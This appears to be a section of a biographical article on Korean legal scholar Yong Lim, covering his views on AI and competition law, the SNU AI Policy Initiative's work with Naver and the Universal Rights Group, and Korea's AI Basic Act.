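Lim observed that AI governance had made the debate about competition more precautionary, whereas competition law traditionally requires evidence of effects. AI governance often lists market concentration among the risks of AI, and its approach is risk-based, meaning that regulators try to identify dangers early and respond in proportion to their seriousness.

Two cases from the hearing illustrate the difference. France had fined Google €250 million, partly for failing to disclose how it used material for Bard, its AI model. The conduct had already taken place, so the authority could establish what had happened. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI raised the longer-term structural concern that an established company might gain control over a new market by financing and supplying a leading newcomer. To act on such a concern, an authority has to predict how the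 market will develop.

He argued that authorities should first decide what they want to achieve, and named four possible aims. The examples here are not his:

- Preventing durable monopolies would direct attention to Nvidia, whose lasting dominance in graphics processors a report commissioned by the KFTC had highlighted.
- Limiting the use of power in one market to gain another would raise questions about Microsoft's building of AI into its operating system.
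- Dealing with abuse inside an ecosystem could mean examining the free credits with which cloud companies attract AI developers, who may then find it hard to leave.
- Faster enforcement would answer the problem in the American search case against Google, which began in 2020 and produced a ruling on liability only in 2024.

These aims can call for different measures. For example, a deadline for investigations would not relieve a shortage of chips, and a rule that opened up the chip supply would not stop a company from favouring its own chatbot on its operating system.

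Lim concluded from the Microsoft antitrust case that authorities should prioritise innovation that can change a market over diluting power in existing ones. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998 largely for suppressing web browsers that threatened to make Windows less important. Windows remained dominant on desktop computers, but much of computing moved to the web and later to smartphones. The European Union's delegation stressed at the hearing that Microsoft's monopoly persists and that the company can still extend it into other markets. The two points are compatible, but Lim's supports protecting the next challenger, while the delegation's supports continued pressure on the incumbent.

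Lim was cautious about predicting structural risks in foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. One reason was that competitive risks vary between models, fields and positions in the supply chain. Data, for example, is a barrier to entry in some cases but not others. Turkey's delegation noted that most popular models were known to use only public data, while the American delegation pointed to healthcare, where a company with its own genetic records could easily dominate a specialised market.

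Another reason was that new layers can upset the relationship between existing ones. Lim mentioned AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent that books a trip may choose among several underlying models, and the agent's maker then controls the relationship with the customer. This resembles his earlier idea of access competition. But if the makers of the leading models also make the leading agents, the new layer strengthens them.

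The American delegation agreed with some of this but argued that a modest, early intervention can avoid a large and imperfect one later. The disagreement is over which mistake does more harm. An unnecessary rule can discourage an efficient partnership, but it can be repealed, whereas a market that has settled around one company may not become competitive again.

In his second contribution, Lim said that caution did not mean leniency and that authorities should get better at assessing risks. He suggested shifting the burden so that companies have to present the benefits of their conduct. Companies usually know their own plans and costs better than an authority does, and the change would make them share that information. The KFTC's amendment three months later also put the burden on platforms to justify certain conduct, but there is no evidence that Lim was involved.

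He also warned that rules may be poorly suited to the risks of AI or fail to account for trade-offs between social goals. In December 2025, the KFTC proposed rules that involve one such trade-off. They would let companies train AI on original data, subject to safeguards and approval by the privacy regulator, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. Wider access to data could help new developers but reduce the privacy of the people the data describe.

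Lim ended with three subjects for further work, including market power that regulation itself creates, for example when only the largest developers can afford to comply. He also asked how to judge the competitive potential of open models, since some companies publish a model's parameters but restrict who may use them.

The third was how to design remedies for AI markets and check that companies obey them. The KFTC faced a version of this problem in September 2025, when it approved a joint venture between the shopping sites Gmarket and AliExpress on the condition that they keep their Korean customers' data separate for three years. Hwang Lee doubted that anyone could monitor the venture's internal data processing well enough to enforce the condition.

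The OECD staff's conclusions from the hearing were close to Lim's cautious position, though they do not necessarily represent the committee's consensus. Their *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) described generative AI as largely competitive at the time and said it was too early to know whether authorities needed new tools. In its December 2024 report on generative AI, the KFTC likewise recommended monitoring and identified no urgent need for enforcement. The commission had said it would draw on the discussions at the June conference where Lim spoke about algorithms, but many other specialists contributed, and his particular influence cannot be traced.

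## The SNU AI Policy Initiative and work on AI governance

Most of Lim's work on AI outside competition law is through the SNU AI Policy Initiative (SAPI), a research programme at Seoul National University's Center for Law and Economics. SAPI publishes policy papers, holds seminars and an annual conference, and advises companies on rules for their own use of AI. Its regular partners include Naver and the Universal Rights Group, a human rights think tank in Geneva.

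### Leadership

SAPI began in 2017, and the university's profile of Lim lists him as its director from that year. The OECD's biography also lists him as co-founder but names no other founder. Competition Policy International's page lists him as co-director instead, and the OECD's page on Haksoo Ko, with whom Lim published *Data Ownership*, gives Ko the same title. Neither page is dated, but Ko's was probably written before October 2022, because it does not mention that he became chair of the privacy regulator that month.

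In *Initial Principal Investigator’s Message*, Ko writes that he gave up his research at another SNU centre, the Center for Trustworthy AI, when he became chair, and that he returned to the university after three years. He may also have left SAPI's leadership when he became chair, which would explain why later sources call Lim simply the director. But Lim had already signed a foreword as "Director" in 2021, while Ko was still at SNU, so the two may have shared the work and used the titles loosely. It is unclear whether Ko has rejoined SAPI's leadership since his return.

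### Naver's AI principles

Naver began consulting SAPI in 2018. Their joint *NAVER-SAPI AI Report* (2021) documents the resulting work, describing how the company wrote its AI ethics principles. Both partners had an interest in making the process look thorough.

In February 2020 SAPI gave Naver reference material and advised it to start from the values it cared about most and to collect opinions from inside and outside the company. Naver's policy research department then worked with SAPI on a report about the company's technology, services and philosophy, and this report became the basis of the principles. Naver's technical leaders reviewed a draft that November. On 3 February 2021 the partners held an online meeting for employees from across the company, and they announced the principles in a joint webinar two weeks later.

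One clause in the draft was headed "Designing a reliable and safe service". Some reviewers worried that the Korean word for "reliable" could also mean "trustworthy", which many people treat as the overall goal of AI ethics. After long discussions with SAPI, Naver changed the heading to "Accounting for safety in service design". The new heading is clearer but weaker, since a company can account for safety and still produce an unsafe service. The text below it, however, commits Naver to designing services that do not harm people.

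The other four principles are human-centred AI, respect for diversity, a balance between reasonable explanation and convenience, and the protection of privacy and data. Most of this could come from any large company's code, but the principle on explanation is more distinctive. Many codes simply call for transparency, whereas Naver promises explanations that users can understand, on request or when necessary, because too much explanation can make a service tiresome. That is sensible for shoe recommendations, where one line about recent searches may be enough, but it leaves Naver to judge what is reasonable even when a user has more at stake.

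The safety principle is also narrower than its heading suggests. Naver explains it in terms of threats to life and physical harm, so a chatbot that insulted people would have to come under the diversity principle, which covers unjust discrimination.

In his foreword to the 2021 report, Lim wrote that nobody could find the right answer from the start, and that societies have always reached acceptable rules for new technologies by trial and error. He took the same view of platform regulation that July, calling for experimentation. He also argued that governing AI is a task for society as a whole as well as the companies that use it.

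Naver planned to follow up the principles with an internal channel where employees could raise questions and get help from outside experts such as SAPI. This plan probably led to CHEC (Consultation on Human-Centered AI's Ethical Considerations), which has run since 2022. According to Naver (2024), CHEC applies the principles to new services from the planning stage onwards, through discussion with the people building them rather than a one-sided inspection.

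Early discussion can save a team from having to rebuild a service after launch. For example, a team that learns during planning that it does not need users' locations can design the service without collecting them. But advisers who depend on a team's cooperation may find it hard to tell that team to stop, and it is unclear whether CHEC can block a launch.

Naver describes the principles as co-developed with SAPI, but SAPI's contribution to CHEC is less clear. In *AI for people*, an article on the European Commission's Futurium website, Naver presents CHEC as a result of their continuing collaboration but does not say which parts SAPI designed. The partners also planned two joint reports, and Naver (2023) posted one of them, a set of case studies for 2022. Naver has since added an ethics code for its generative AI tools and a framework for assessing AI risks, but does not credit SAPI with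 either.

### The human rights papers

SAPI and the Universal Rights Group have published a set of papers every year since 2022 on a human rights-based approach to technology. This approach applies existing duties from the design of a technology to its use, whereas a company that writes its own principles can decide what to leave out.

Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies. The usual standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should publicly commit to respecting human rights and investigate whom its work might harm. It should act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and report on it. If it has caused harm, it should help put that right. The principles are not legally binding, though some countries have turned parts of them into law.

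*A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), an article on the history of Korean AI governance, describes the chatbot Lee Luda, which the start-up ScatterLab launched in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted hundreds of thousands of users within a month. It also made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data, because it answered with whole sentences retrieved from a database of real conversations. ScatterLab had collected these conversations through its other services without proper consent.

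The article presents the case as a turning point in Korean policy. The following application of human rights to the case is only an illustration. Before training the chatbot, ScatterLab would have listed the people it could affect, including groups it might insult and the people who wrote the original messages, who might never use it. Their rights to privacy and equal treatment would have given the company reasons to obtain consent, remove identifying details and test for abuse before launch. It would also have needed a way for people to complain and have their messages deleted.

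ScatterLab did some of this afterwards. It withdrew the chatbot, and in April 2021 the privacy regulator fined the company and ordered it to correct its practices. ScatterLab had relied on an exception for scientific research using pseudonymised data, but the regulator found that it had not disguised the data well enough and that sending people's sentences to strangers was not research. The company later wrote ethics principles and added software to detect abuse. In tests, its new model reportedly averaged 99.78% non-toxicity. If that is the share of acceptable replies, a service sending a million replies a day would send 2,200 toxic ones.

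Compared with a company's own code, the approach makes it harder to overlook people who are not customers. It is less helpful when rights conflict. For example, a strict filter protects people from abuse but may also stop a user from discussing abuse they have suffered. Human rights law gives a company only general guidance on how strict the filter should be. A full investigation is also expensive for a small firm.

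The series has moved from theory towards such practical problems. The first set, in December 2022, offered a general framework and stressed that the same technology can both advance and damage human rights. According to the Universal Rights Group, it led to a two-day retreat in May 2023 on what the Human Rights Council should do about new technologies. The second set applied the approach to AI, including AI start-ups. It also considered whether the Council could develop guidance for states and companies, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Policy Dialogue on a Human Rights-Based Approach to Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The third, in 2024, dealt with implementation.

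A fourth set of papers was launched in Geneva on 5 December 2025 under the title "Operationalizing the Framework", according to the United Nations' *Policy Report Launch Event* (2025). Stephan Sonnenberg, a SAPI professor, wrote two of the four papers, and Aly Moosa of the Gates Foundation and Marc Limon of the Universal Rights Group wrote one each. Lim was project manager for all four and for the related consultations. His part in the earlier sets is less clear.

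South Korea's diplomatic mission in Geneva has supported the series. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, South Korea also leads the Human Rights Council's resolutions on new digital technologies and human rights. The country can therefore use the papers to support its diplomatic work, while SAPI gains an audience of diplomats that a university programme would otherwise struggle to reach.

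SAPI, the Universal Rights Group and the Korean mission presented the third set at the UN in Geneva on 5 December 2024. Lim said that the event offered "actionable strategies" for building human rights into new technology, and that SAPI would work more closely with policymakers and industry. Park Woo Chul, a lawyer at Naver, then presented CHEC as a practical example. CHEC is an imperfect example because it applies principles that Naver based on its own values. It shows how a company can bring outside concerns into product design, but not what happens when a human rights duty conflicts with the company's plans.

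### Funding and company ties

It is unclear who funds SAPI as a whole. Public money supported some of the work. The Korean mission backed the human rights papers, and a National Research Foundation grant, with money from the science ministry, funded Lim's 2024 article with Park and Cho. Accounts of the work with Naver describe a collaboration and do not mention fees.

Meta has supported related research at the university. In September 2021 it announced a $50 million fund for research on the metaverse, or shared virtual worlds, and chose SNU as a recipient for work on ethical technology, according to Buaeri, in *Facebook to Invest $50 Million in Metaverse Research*. In June 2022 Meta and SNU opened XR Hub Korea, a centre for policy research on extended reality (XR), which covers virtual and augmented reality. Lee (2022), in *Meta, Seoul National University jointly set up XR research center*,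 reported that the hub's first events would discuss the ethical collection of biometric data. This matters for XR because headsets can record eye and body movements.

Meta lists Lim as a member of its XR academic network, and his OECD biography says he has helped industry develop safeguards for XR. It is unconfirmed whether Meta has funded SAPI.

Critics of corporate funding in AI ethics, such as Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, have compared it to the tobacco industry's support for health research. Their argument is about large technology companies in general, not SAPI. Funding can influence which questions researchers study even if it doesn't change their conclusions. But researchers who keep their distance from companies learn less about how products are made, and SAPI could hardly have influenced Naver's principles from outside.

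The issue matters more for Lim than for most AI ethicists because he also comments on competition cases. SAPI had been working with Naver for about three years when he discussed the KFTC's fine on the company at the July 2021 panel. His recorded remarks do not suggest that he favoured Naver, and he proposed a duty to report algorithm changes in advance, which would have burdened the company.

### The Seoul conference and advisory work

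SAPI's annual Seoul AI Policy Conference brings together academics, officials and companies. SAPI held the 2025 conference jointly with the Center for Trustworthy AI on 21 August. It was about coexistence in the age of AI, and one of its subjects was the use of AI in court. The 2026 conference, in June, was broader. *Media*, the center's list of press coverage, mentions sessions on energy, finance, journalism, the protection of children, and competition and industrial policy.

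Daryl Lim, not Yong Lim, was announced for the 2026 panel on open data and open models, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim speaks at Seoul AI Policy Conference*. Yong Lim's public comments around the conferences are harder to find. In August 2024, a headline on the news site ZDNet Korea quoted him as saying that South Korea should lead global AI governance, according to the Center for Trustworthy AI's list.

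Lim is also an academic member of the OECD's expert group on AI, data and privacy. The group brings together specialists in AI policy and privacy law, who often use the same words differently. For example, an AI developer may use "fairness" to mean equal results across groups, while a privacy lawyer may use it to mean handling data in ways people would expect. Members do not speak for the OECD, and Lim's individual contributions are undocumented.

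Details of his advice to the Korean government are similarly scarce, and no specific recommendation to a ministry or regulator is on record. The clearest working relationship is with the foreign ministry, through its mission in Geneva.

### The AI Basic Act

Lim's most substantial published comments on Korean AI legislation are in the 2024 article, which he and his co-authors finished eight months before parliament passed the AI Basic Act. The article describes a policy of promoting AI first and regulating it later. The government's 2020 ethical standards, for instance, explicitly aimed to avoid constraints on research and industrial growth. Lee Luda made the public more aware of the risks, and lawmakers began to propose stricter rules without giving up the older policy.

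The resulting bills differed widely. Under one from July 2021, developers were only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy, with no penalties for failing to do so. Another, four months later, imposed specific duties on developers and gave users rights regarding high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or lending. A 2023 bill added criminal penalties but also referred to the principle of permitting technology first and regulating it afterwards, a combination the article calls incongruous.

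Lim and his co-authors did not say which bill they preferred. They expected the National Assembly to weigh the costs and benefits of each proposal rather than copy a foreign law such as the European Union's AI Act, and they thought South Korea would need the political will to experiment.

The AI Basic Act passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), the act aims to promote the industry and set basic rules. It covers companies that develop AI or use it in their services, and places transparency and safety duties on those offering generative, high-performance or "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI resembles the high-risk AI of the earlier bills. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

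APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights groups, argue that the law is too weak because it bans no uses of AI, defines high-impact AI narrowly, offers too little to people harmed by AI, and exempts defence and national security. The European law does ban some uses, so the article was largely right that South Korea would not simply copy it.

Lim has no known comments on the Act itself. A newspaper headline from the 2026 Seoul conference called for the Act to focus on promotion rather than regulation, but it does not identify the speaker.
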